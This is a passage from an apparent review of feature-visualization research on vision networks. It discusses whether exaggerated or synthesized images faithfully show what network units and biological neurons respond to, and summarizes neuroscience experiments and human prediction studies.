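| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimize its errors | No |
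| It consists of straight pieces joined together | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | No |
| Its response can change only so fast as the image changes | Only if the limit is strict enough |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Not in general |
| It is a weighted sum of a single input plus a constant, or never changes | Yes |

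Even for a weighted sum, the images that produce the strongest and weakest responses show whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the response, but not by how much. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, whose brightnesses a and b run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit computes 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b), and another computes 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b). Both respond most when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and least when the colors are swapped. But when both pixels are white, the first unit's response is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

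For weighted sums, a penalty on the search can solve this problem. Suppose the search starts from gray and the length of the total change is limited. For the first unit, the best image brightens the first pixel nine times as much as it darkens the second. For the second unit, those proportions are reversed, so the two images differ and reveal the weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention that such a penalty could make prediction reliable for weighted sums. It wouldn't work as neatly for a unit deep in a network, because there a pixel's importance depends on the rest of the image.

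The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that a function with the same extremes and quite different behavior always exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often networks learn them. People can therefore do better than chance at predicting the behavior of real units from visualizations without contradicting the theorem.

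The theorem also concerns a viewer who has only the extreme images. Adding the five or ten photographs that activate the unit most wouldn't remove the difficulty, since two functions can share several peaks and differ between those peaks. But a researcher who can also read the network's weights, or measure its response to many ordinary photographs, has information that the theorem doesn't cover. The limit might also not apply to networks built to respond more smoothly or more linearly.

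Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing how directly a search proceeds with how well people had understood each of 84 units in an earlier study. They started from photographs that strongly activated a unit and measured how sharply the search turned between steps. Units for which it turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier for people to understand, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and understanding. But how far the whole search strayed from a straight line was unrelated to understanding (0.02). The evidence is preliminary and favorable only for the beginning of the search, before the picture has moved far from the photograph.

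### Units with more than one meaning

A unit's maximum differs most from its ordinary behavior when the unit responds to several kinds of thing. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit in a version of AlexNet that responds to both human and lion faces. These have something in common, but other units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to things that seem unrelated.

Running the search again from different random noise often doesn't reveal the other meanings, because the results tend to look alike. Nguyen and colleagues list several remedies. A researcher can sort the training photographs into groups and start one search from each group's average, temporarily switch off some of the network's connections, or raise a second unit's activation at the same time. Raising "bird" with "apron" produces a different bird than raising "bird" with "candles". Like the reward for variety that exposed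 the fur-texture unit, each remedy adds choices that affect the outcome, such as how different two pictures have to be.

Exaggeration can even reverse which meaning looks more important. Suppose a unit's response reaches 4 for photographs of cats and 5 for photographs of cars. If a search can push the response to 20 with cat features but only to 12 with car features, the picture will show a cat. A viewer would guess that the unit mainly detects cats, even though cars activate it more in ordinary photographs.

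A caricature has an advantage when a unit responds to both cars and cats. If it starts from a photograph of a car, its target includes many other units that respond to cars but not to cats. Switching to cat features would raise the shared unit's activation, but it would weaken the others and add responses that the photograph didn't produce. A score that penalizes a change of direction heavily enough will therefore keep the picture close to cars. The caricature doesn't reveal that the shared unit also responds to cats, but it isn't meant to.

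### Faces beyond the natural range

Exaggerated faces offer a partial test of whether the human brain processes an extreme version of something the same way as an ordinary one. In *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023) used functional MRI to scan nine people as they looked at faces that ranged from fairly natural to grotesque. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the combined activity of many neurons.

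They built a face-space from 50 photographs of men by finding the main ways the faces varied together in shape and texture. Each picture exaggerated the average face along one of the first three of these dimensions. Before the scans, participants moved each face away from the average until it stopped looking natural. The mean of their settings marked the boundary of naturalness, and the standard deviation of their settings was the unit of distance. The faces shown in the scanner lay one standard deviation inside the boundary, on it, or one, three or six standard deviations beyond it.

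A separate scan with ordinary pictures located the parts of each person's visual cortex that responded most to faces, objects or scenes. The average response in the face-selective areas, including the fusiform face area, did not change significantly across the five levels of exaggeration, although Elson and colleagues had expected it to increase with more exaggerated faces. The response in object-selective areas did increase (p = 0.004), and was clearly stronger for the most extreme faces than for the most natural ones.

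Exaggeration seems to bring in different processing in this case, but the evidence is limited. When Elson and colleagues compared only the most and least extreme faces, the effect of exaggeration differed significantly between face, object and scene areas. With all five levels of exaggeration, that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). Face-selective areas still responded more strongly to the pictures overall than object-selective areas. So the extreme faces seem to have recruited extra cortex while still producing the usual response in face-selective areas.

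The face areas may still have been sensitive to the exaggeration even though their average response stayed flat. In the right fusiform face area, the pattern of activity across small volumes of tissue became more consistent as the faces became more extreme. If some neurons respond more along a given axis and others less, as axis coding predicts, their changes could cancel out in the average while the pattern becomes clearer. Elson and colleagues also suggest that the response may already have been at its ceiling, since even their mildest faces were distinctive enough to look like particular individuals.

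Exaggeration changed the curves, colors, textures and outlines of the faces. This may have given them visual properties more typical of objects, which could explain the extra activity in object-selective areas. Elson and colleagues consider this possible even if people still saw the pictures as faces. Turning the faces upside down had no detectable effect on the responses, which also hints that basic image properties mattered.

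Unusual colors or textures in a network visualization may likewise activate units that have little to do with its subject. The similarity ends there, because Elson and colleagues exaggerated the pictures along dimensions of the image and did not search for whatever would produce the strongest response. They also measured where brain activity occurred, not the steps that led to it.

Adaptation experiments give mixed evidence on whether the natural range matters. Elson and colleagues cite one study in which more extreme faces produced a stronger aftereffect only up to the edge of the natural range, and another in which changing the height of the eyes and mouth kept strengthening the aftereffect beyond that range. How far a face can be exaggerated before the brain processes it differently may depend on the kind of exaggeration.

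### Images that excite real neurons

The best evidence that extreme images can still be informative comes from experiments that synthesized images to excite living neurons. In *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the responses of neurons in macaques to guide the search for such images. A generator network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images, beginning with 40 gray textures. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded a neuron's spikes. The computer kept the ten images that produced the most spikes and made 30 new ones by recombining and altering the lists of numbers behind the more successful images. It repeated this for up to 250 generations.

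They ran 35 such experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of five monkeys, and responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 33. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural one in 16 experiments, and the synthetic image drew the stronger response in 14 of these. In one of the other two, the neurons at the recording site responded slightly more to photographs of a familiar caretaker in a mask and gown.

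Images synthesized for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink and brown region with dark spots. The neuron responded far more strongly to the late synthetic images than to any of 2,550 natural images. Among the natural images, it responded most strongly to monkeys, especially their heads and torsos. The synthetic picture plausibly contained what the neuron responded to in pictures of monkeys, although it didn't look like a realistic monkey.

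Ponce and colleagues then tested whether such pictures could predict responses to new photographs. They used a late layer of AlexNet to find photographs that were similar to a synthetic image, moderately different or very different, and showed these to the same neurons. The similar photographs produced stronger responses than the others, but weaker ones than the synthetic image. Researchers can independently measure which edge angle a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1) prefers, and the synthetic images for V1 neurons mostly contained edges at that angle.

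These results show that an image can drive a neuron beyond its usual range and still reflect what drives it in ordinary photographs. They support faithfulness in the encoding and prediction senses, but not necessarily in the processing sense, because the experiments recorded only the neuron's output, not the processing that produced it. When Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated the pictures, the ranking of images by neural response stayed more stable for natural images than for synthetic ones. A neuron's tolerance of such changes may therefore depend on how extreme the image is.

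Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, trained a network to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in the V1 of mice. They used it to synthesize the image that should excite each neuron most, then showed these images to the mice and recorded from the same neurons. The images excited the neurons significantly more than control images did. They also contained complex features common in natural scenes, rather than the simple striped patches expected from textbooks. The same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo published related work on controlling populations of neurons with synthesized images.

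Later studies look beyond the single best image. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* also synthesizes images from a model and shows them to the same neurons, but to find which changes to an image a neuron tolerates. It reports that neurons tend to tolerate more changes than the neurons that send them signals. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* applies models of this kind to macaques and describes neurons that are selective for two features. A single image chosen to produce the strongest response could easily miss this dual selectivity.

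Ponce and colleagues call their images "super-stimuli" because they may excite a neuron more than anything the animal would ever encounter. Biologists know a similar effect in behavior, where a supernormal stimulus provokes a stronger reaction than the natural thing it resembles. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that newly hatched herring gulls pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. Peak shift is a related effect that arises through learning.

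Some classic gull results are less straightforward than textbooks suggest. In Tinbergen's first counts, chicks pecked more at a bill with a black spot than at one with the natural red spot. He later adjusted the figures, reasoning that the chicks had seen the red-spotted model too often and lost interest in it. The biologist Carel ten Cate drew attention to this adjustment, and when he and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009, their results broadly supported it. These doubts concern the color of the spot, not the chicks' preference for the rod. But even a reliable preference for the rod would show only that a few features can trigger pecking, not that a chick's brain processes a rod and a parent's head in the same way throughout.

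### Equal responses with different timing

Two images can excite a neuron equally and still affect it differently. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for the same recording site, one with a generator that tended to produce textures and the other with a generator that produced realistic objects. They analyzed 154 such pairs of searches in two macaques, at three stages of the visual system from V1, the earliest, to posterior inferotemporal cortex, the latest. The table shows how often each search significantly raised the response.

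| Area | Texture-like images | Object-like images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The choice of generator, which is a learned prior, can therefore change the conclusion. A researcher with only the object generator might have concluded that nothing could excite the V1 neurons much more than the starting images did. In the highest visual area studied, both generators worked about equally well, but their pictures could look very different. For one recording site, one search produced a curved brown surface and the other produced a bird-like creature on grass. The creature's neck had a curved edge similar to the surface's, and the two sets of images produced about the same firing rate.

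The search scored images by the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after they appeared, but similar averages came from different processing, as the timing of the responses showed. In the latest area, texture-like images produced stronger responses up to about 90 milliseconds, and object-like images did so from 110 milliseconds onward. Across 87 pairs of searches, the images tended to be less alike when the timing of the two responses differed more (a correlation of −0.29), while the difference in average firing rate had no significant relation to how alike they were.

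Wang and Ponce considered whether such neurons respond to unrelated things, as polysemantic units do, or to a local feature that the two pictures share, and they favor the shared feature. They estimated which parts of each picture mattered most to the response. The resulting maps agreed more for pictures from the same site than for pictures from different sites, but the agreement was weak, with a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites. On one network's measure of overall similarity, pictures from the same site scored 0.414 and pictures from different sites scored 0.397. Shared features probably explain some of the pairs, but these differences are too small to rule out unrelated meanings in others.

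The same comparison also gives reason not to assume that network units behave like neurons. When Wang and Ponce ran both searches on units in artificial networks, the texture-like images produced stronger responses at every layer, even the last, whose units represent object categories. Neurons in the last visual area tested showed no such preference overall. The fact that synthetic images can excite neurons is therefore only indirect evidence about what similar images show in a classifier.

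A neuron's response may also stop rising if exaggeration continues. Wang and Ponce took the final images from object-like searches and changed them step by step along 10 to 20 directions. After searches that had strongly raised the response, 52 percent of the directions that affected the neuron's response showed a peak, with weaker responses on both sides, and 12 percent showed a steady rise or fall. After less successful searches, 25 percent of these directions showed a peak and 36 percent a steady rise or fall.

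The search method produces part of this pattern, because a successful search ends near a peak, and moving away from a peak lowers the response. But the pattern also suggests how these curves could be consistent with the ramps that other researchers found in face cells. A ramp may be one side of a peak, measured over a range that doesn't reach the peak itself. If so, exaggerating a face would strengthen the response only up to the peak, and exaggerating it further in the same direction would weaken the response.

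## Whether exaggerated images help people predict a network

The caricature argument's last premise is that people can read the exaggerated picture correctly. Researchers have tested a version of this by asking people to predict how a unit in a network will respond to photographs they haven't seen. Exaggerated images help, but photographs that strongly activate the same unit help at least as much, and considerably more in the most common version of the test.

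### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that most later studies use. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate one channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activate it very weakly. They also see two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The participant picks the one they think activates the channel strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the answer.

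In the first experiment, ten participants sometimes saw synthetic reference images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and sometimes photographs from ImageNet. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to 50 percent, the rate for guessing. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often very confident.

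Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them. A second experiment, with 23 participants, tested whether inexperience explained this, but people who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. Using channels that earlier researchers had picked out as especially interpretable didn't help much either.

The number of reference images mattered more. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it rose 8 points to 72 percent for synthetic images and 18 points to 91 percent for photographs. One possible reason for the larger gain with photographs is that viewers can work out what nine different scenes have in common, whereas the synthetic images also share artifacts of the search that generated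 them.

One could object that the test favors photographs, because the images people judge are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is a fair answer if we want pictures to be faithful in the prediction sense, but it leaves open how people reached their answers. Suppose a unit responds to dog fur, and all nine photographs show dogs on lawns. Someone who wrongly thinks the unit detects grass will still choose a new photograph of a dog on a lawn over one of a kitchen. The photographs lead this person to the right answer without showing what the unit responds to. Building an image from scratch was supposed to avoid this problem by separating the feature a unit responds to from things that often appear alongside it.

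### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues followed up with a task in which matching whole scenes doesn't help (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a square patch covered in a uniform color. In one copy the patch was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. With the dog on the lawn, they would need to know whether the unit depends on the fur or the grass.

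Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the reference images. The first two authors also did the task to estimate the best that people could do.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
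| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for synthetic images. Among the online participants, only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images therefore helped, but no more than photographs did, and combining the two did not help further.

With the reference images, people scored only about 4 points higher than they would have by following either of two simple rules that require no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would give 63 percent accuracy, as would always choosing the copy whose patch hides less contrast.

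People also disagreed about what the synthetic images meant. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often pairs of participants made the same choices, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.33 for people shown photographs, 0.28 for people shown no reference images, and 0.14 for people shown synthetic images.

Photographs had a large advantage in the first task but not in this one, so part of that advantage may have come from matching scenes. But this task was also much harder, which left less room for a difference to appear. The patches all had the same size and shape and could cover only part of what a unit responds to. In some pairs the two copies produced similar activations, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. The low scores are therefore partly due to the test items, but they still don't support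 the idea that synthetic images are especially good at showing what causes a response.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Both of these studies used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph task again to test nine networks. The largest had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

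Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the study compared them. The study made no synthetic images for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no accepted way to do so. People did better with synthetic images from a network trained to withstand adversarial examples than with those from its ordinary counterpart, as one might expect, since a search has fewer ways to exploit such a network. Photographs were still far more helpful.

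The most important result for exaggeration came from a slightly harder version of the task. Until then, people had chosen between two photographs from the very ends of a unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with photographs from around the 99th percentile and kept the same reference images. Photographs at that level still activate the unit unusually strongly, since only about 500 in a collection of 50,000 activate it more. Even so, accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images.

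The activations formed a single distribution that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. If a unit's strongest responses had come from a separate group of images with different content, this test might have been unfair. The drop fits the concern raised by the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues that a unit's extreme responses need not determine its responses in between. Here people had trouble even just short of the extreme. Scores with the synthetic images had less room to drop, however, because they were already fairly low.

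Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2023) instead used a matching task, with five sets of example photographs, to estimate an upper limit on how much synthetic images can explain. They concluded that the images do not sufficiently explain hidden units (*Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*).

### What a correct answer measures

A participant can answer correctly in the two-photograph task without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other photograph is probably the right choice. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which show almost nothing about what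 activates it.

If people relied only on the strongly activating images, their scores should have fallen to 50 percent. They scored 60.0 percent for units in ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for those in ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. This difference in baselines is large enough to reverse a comparison from the 2023 study, in which people scored 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer. Those scores are about 27 points above baseline for the transformer but only 23 for ResNet-50.

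The control that Borowski and colleagues used in 2020 could not have detected this, because it removed the strongly and weakly activating images together. Several participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions, so the reported accuracies probably overstate their understanding. The main comparison is more reliable, because photographs also helped more than synthetic images when people saw only strongly activating images and could not answer by elimination.

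The control also gives exaggeration some support. Going from middling photographs to the strongest ones raised people's accuracy on ResNet-50 from 60 to 83 percent, although the two figures come from different experiments. Extreme photographs are therefore clearly informative, but the older studies don't show any further benefit from images that go beyond the range of photographs. Part of the improvement may also come from showing the feature at all, rather than a strong version of it, because a middling photograph may not contain the feature.

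Another way to find out what the task measures is to have a computer do it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and that its developers adjusted to agree with human judgments. For each of the two new photographs, the method calculates

average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

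and favors the photograph with the higher result. Suppose one photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, for a difference of 0.3, and the other has 0.4 and 0.5, for a difference of −0.1. The method favors the first, and the gap of 0.4 determines how confident it is. A unit's score is the average probability of a correct choice over 20 such pairs.

These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human accuracy across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Noise in the human data limited the expected correlation for units to about 0.82. The method also predicted which units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 people would find easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants did best on the first group and worst on the second.

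DreamSim compares the images without any information about the units, and it reproduced almost all of the predictable variation in human scores. The simplest reading is that the task largely measures whether the reference images look like the photograph that activates the unit, though people may do something more sophisticated that happens to give similar results. The same method also predicted average human accuracy with synthetic references, with a correlation of 0.95 across networks. A synthetic image might therefore do badly in this task because it doesn't look much like any photograph, even if it contains exactly what drives the unit.

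The nine-network study found no clear connection between interpretability and performance when people saw photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues used an automated measure to compare 835 networks with more than 70 million units in total, and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of −0.54). GoogLeNet was the most interpretable. This larger comparison used photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether units in more accurate networks are also harder to interpret from synthetic images. It also shares any flaws in the human task, including the possibility of answering by elimination.

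### Pointing, describing and rating

Colin and colleagues dropped the two-way choice to avoid the problem of elimination. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, and showed people a synthetic image of each feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active in each photograph. One group then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Another group described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

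A click's score depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all points in the photograph, corrected so that a point of average activation always scores 50. Suppose 70 percent of a photograph lies below its average activation, as happens when a feature is active only in a small area. A click on a point that outranks 85 percent of the photograph is halfway between the 70th and 100th percentiles, so it scores 75, halfway between 50 and 100. Without the correction, scores for features with small and large active areas would not be comparable.

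The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Median scores for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary classifier of about the same size. People can therefore learn enough from such a display to make useful predictions about a new photograph, even without a second image to help them by elimination. But they saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the study doesn't show how much the synthetic image helped, if at all.

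Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People felt most confident describing features from DINOv2, even though their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least on that network. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this gap between plausibility and faithfulness. Because of it, a viewer's sense that an exaggerated picture is easy to read is weak evidence that they have read it correctly.

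A 2026 test of newer synthetic images has this limitation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* compares three methods of generating images for 100 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS got the highest ratings from people and from both models, and its images led to the most consistent descriptions.

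Synthetic images have become clearer since the studies of 2020 and 2021, which used a method from 2017. The accuracies in those studies may therefore underestimate how well current images help people predict a network's responses. But the raters never had to predict a response. If a method turned every feature into a sharp picture of a dog, raters would agree and give high marks, even for features that respond only to fur. Using AI raters doesn't remove this problem, because they judged the same thing people did.

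### Observers and activation caricatures

None of these studies showed people an activation caricature, which exaggerates a whole layer's response to one photograph. They used images made to show what a single channel, unit or learned feature responds to in general, whereas a caricature is meant to show what the layer represents about a particular photograph.

Some differences might favor caricatures. A caricature can keep much of the photograph's appearance, so it may suffer less from looking unnatural. It also draws on many units at once. In Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), *Local vs Distributed Representations*, 560 people found features that combine many units easier to interpret than single units, especially in the deepest layers of ResNet-50. But a program had selected those features as directions that each represent one visual pattern, and everything else in the comparison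 was a photograph. A photograph's whole activation vector mixes many such patterns, so a caricature of it could be harder to interpret than either those features or single units.

Caricatures are also at a disadvantage because their viewers already have the original photograph, so a caricature is useful only if it adds something. The closest evidence comes from the occlusion experiment, in which people did no better with a combination of five photographs and four synthetic images than with photographs alone.

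In the face experiments, a caricature could speed up naming without being the best likeness. An exaggerated image might similarly help someone recognize that a unit responds to fur rather than grass, without helping them judge how strongly an ordinary photograph will activate it. The collapse at the 99th percentile is consistent with this. But people who name a caricature already know the person, whereas someone looking at a visualization has usually never encountered the unit. That viewer is more like the undergraduates who judged drawings of strangers and saw no advantage in caricatures. Response times don't support the analogy either, because people took longer with synthetic images than with photographs.

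A direct test could follow the design of the face studies. One group would see only the fox photograph, a second would also see its caricature, and a third would see the photograph with an image that weakens the layer's response about as much as the caricature strengthens it. Everyone would then judge which of two new photographs produces an activation vector closer to the fox's. If the second group did better than the third, the direction of the change would matter, as it does when people do better with caricatures than with anti-caricatures. The caricature would be worth making only if the second group also did better than the first.

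## Limiting the exaggeration and checking the result

Exaggerated images might compare better with photographs if the search didn't reward every increase in the response, however extreme. Newer methods restrict the search, and their pictures are usually easier to recognize. But the restriction may add the recognizable content, so a researcher still has to find out where that content came from.

### Keeping the frequencies of photographs

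*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) limits how much fine detail an image can contain. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, from very broad to very fine. Each pattern has a magnitude (the strength of its contrast) and a phase (the position of its light and dark stripes). The search in *Feature Visualization* adjusts both. Fel and colleagues found that, on a vision transformer, this search produced images with far more energy in the fine stripes than photographs have.

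The MACO method sets each frequency's magnitude to its average over the ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases, because people recognize objects mainly by phase. The search can still line up stripes to form an edge or an eye, but it can't raise fine-grained contrast above that of a typical photograph. MACO also randomly crops the image and adds noise at each step, for much the same purpose as jitter.

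Fel and colleagues tested the method by measuring the distance between each picture's intermediate-layer activations and those of photographs of the same category. For one vision transformer, the distance was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the older search. Other networks were also more likely to assign MACO's pictures to the intended category. Given pictures generated from a ResNet, VGG16, a separate classifier, did so for 90 percent of MACO's and 20 percent of the older method's.

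In a version of the covered-patch task with 174 participants, people who saw MACO's pictures made the correct choice significantly more often than people who saw the older ones. People who saw the older pictures did not do significantly better than people who saw none. No group saw photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO's pictures help as much as photographs do.

MACO's random crops and noise weaken the response. In one vision transformer, the full method raised the category score to 5.1. The score reached 8.2 without the random crops and 11.7 without the crops or the noise, while the pictures became less like photographs. The older search followed the same pattern, reaching 3.2 with its own random transformations and 12.4 without them. Fixing the magnitudes therefore seems to weaken the response only a little, and most of the reduction comes from the crops and noise.

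A weaker response may be closer to the ordinary range, so it isn't necessarily a loss. A more serious problem is that a network may depend on something photographs rarely contain. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing such a feature may require a picture whose frequencies differ from those of photographs. If a network relied on fine speckle, for example, MACO would make it look more sensible than it is.

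The choice of search also complicates comparisons between networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used a search that adjusts both magnitude and phase on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, including their intermediate layers. The transformer's pictures for categories were more abstract and diffuse than the convolutional networks'. They attribute this to transformers combining information from across the whole image, but they judged the pictures by eye. Given the excess of fine stripes that Fel and colleagues found, the search could also have contributed to the difference.

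### Staying close to a photograph

Another approach starts from a photograph and makes every departure from it costly. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) raises the response of a chosen unit or category while penalizing changes in an early layer's activation vector:

score = response(image) − λ × |early(image) − early(photograph)|

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit that an edit moves the early activations. Suppose one edit to the photograph raises the response by 6 and moves the early activations by 10, while a more drastic edit raises it by 10 and moves them by 40. The drastic edit scores higher at λ = 0.1 (6 versus 5), but the modest one scores higher at λ = 0.2 (4 versus 2).

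Without the penalty, new content spreads over the whole image, and with a very large λ the photograph doesn't visibly change. Useful values lie between these extremes. They differed between two networks but varied little across images within each network, so a researcher may need to find a suitable λ only once per network layer.

Measuring distance in an early layer works better than measuring it in pixels. Pixel by pixel, a square striped in two similar grays is closer to a plain square of either gray than the two plain squares are to each other. Yet people notice the stripes at once, and edge detectors in the early layers respond strongly to them. A pixel penalty therefore lets the search cover the background with faint patterns. A penalty in a late layer allows distortions that people can easily see, because they barely change that layer's activations.

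The penalty also seems to keep the network's processing more normal. Using a comparison of internal activations introduced by Geirhos and colleagues, moderately penalized accentuations were more similar to photographs of their category than those photographs were to one another. Some similarity is expected because an accentuation starts as a photograph of that category, but the similarity was weaker without the penalty.

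*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether the pictures help people predict what activates a unit, using deliberately difficult cases. For each of 50 units, the experimenters chose a photograph that strongly activated the unit but differed as much as possible from the one that activated it most. Participants guessed which of two other images, both similar to the chosen photograph, would activate the unit. They were right 58.4 percent of the time after seeing an accentuation of the chosen photograph, 55.9 percent after seeing the most strongly activating photograph, and 50.3 percent after seeing neither.

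The advantage of accentuations was statistically significant (p = 0.021) but small, and the design favored accentuations by making the comparison photograph a poor match. Participants without an explanation did best on 17 of the units, compared with 22 for accentuations and 14 for photographs. So an accentuation may explain an unusual response slightly better than a single typical photograph. The result doesn't overturn the earlier findings, in which people usually saw nine photographs.

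An image can stay close to a photograph and still push a response well beyond its usual range. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a network model of the visual system to design nearly invisible changes to photographs, then showed the results to macaques. At one recording site in the inferotemporal cortex, the original photographs produced 54 to 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones produced an average of 514.

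### Matching activations instead of raising them

*VITAL* starts with 50 reference images, either photographs of a category or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most. It then searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images, rather than one that maximizes a response.

The method compares two distributions by sorting each channel's activations from lowest to highest and adding up the squared differences. Suppose a channel detects eyes and has four positions, and the references typically give 0, 0, 4 and 5 because they contain two eyes. A picture covered in eyes might give 4, 5, 5 and 6, for a penalty of 16 + 25 + 1 + 1 = 43. A picture with two eyes has no penalty, wherever the eyes are.

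This discourages the repeated patterns common in activation maximization, but it only partly constrains how parts are arranged. *VITAL* reports distorted structure in some pictures, such as one of a Persian cat. The method would probably have removed the extra heads from the fox caricature, making the fox more realistic but hiding how loosely the late layers record the number and position of heads.

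References can introduce irrelevant content too. If most photographs of a bird have grass in the background, matching their activations will add grass even to the visualization of a unit that detects beaks. For units inside a network, *VITAL* therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response.

*VITAL*'s pictures are much easier to recognize than MACO's. CLIP identified the intended category in 66.6 percent of *VITAL*'s pictures for ResNet-50, 12.9 percent of MACO's and 69.1 percent of real photographs. When 58 participants described the pictures in their own words, their descriptions of *VITAL*'s were also closer to the correct category. These results are partly to be expected, because *VITAL* copies the statistics of photographs of that category. The results show that the pictures are recognizable, but not that the pictures help people predict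 the network's responses.

*VITAL* also tested 90 inner units of ResNet-50, comparing synthetic pictures with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A randomly chosen *VITAL* picture activated the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set about 56 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for MACO and 31 percent for the older search. By this measure, *VITAL*'s pictures roughly match the strongest photographs without exaggerating the response, while the other two methods usually fall short of them even though they are supposed to maximize it.

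### Searching with an image generator

The strongest priors come from image generators. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step to make an image. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) steer this process toward an image that produces a requested activation vector. At each step, they estimate what the finished image will look like, run that estimate through the network under study, and measure the squared distance between the resulting vector and the requested one. They then adjust the next step to reduce that distance.

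They tested the method on vectors from 200 photographs and compared it with a generator that other researchers had trained to turn activation vectors directly into images. For ResNet-50, the table shows the average squared distance from the requested vector.

| Image | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Made by the steered diffusion model | 8.6 |
| Nearest other photograph in the collection | 70.7 |
| Made by the trained generator | 277 |

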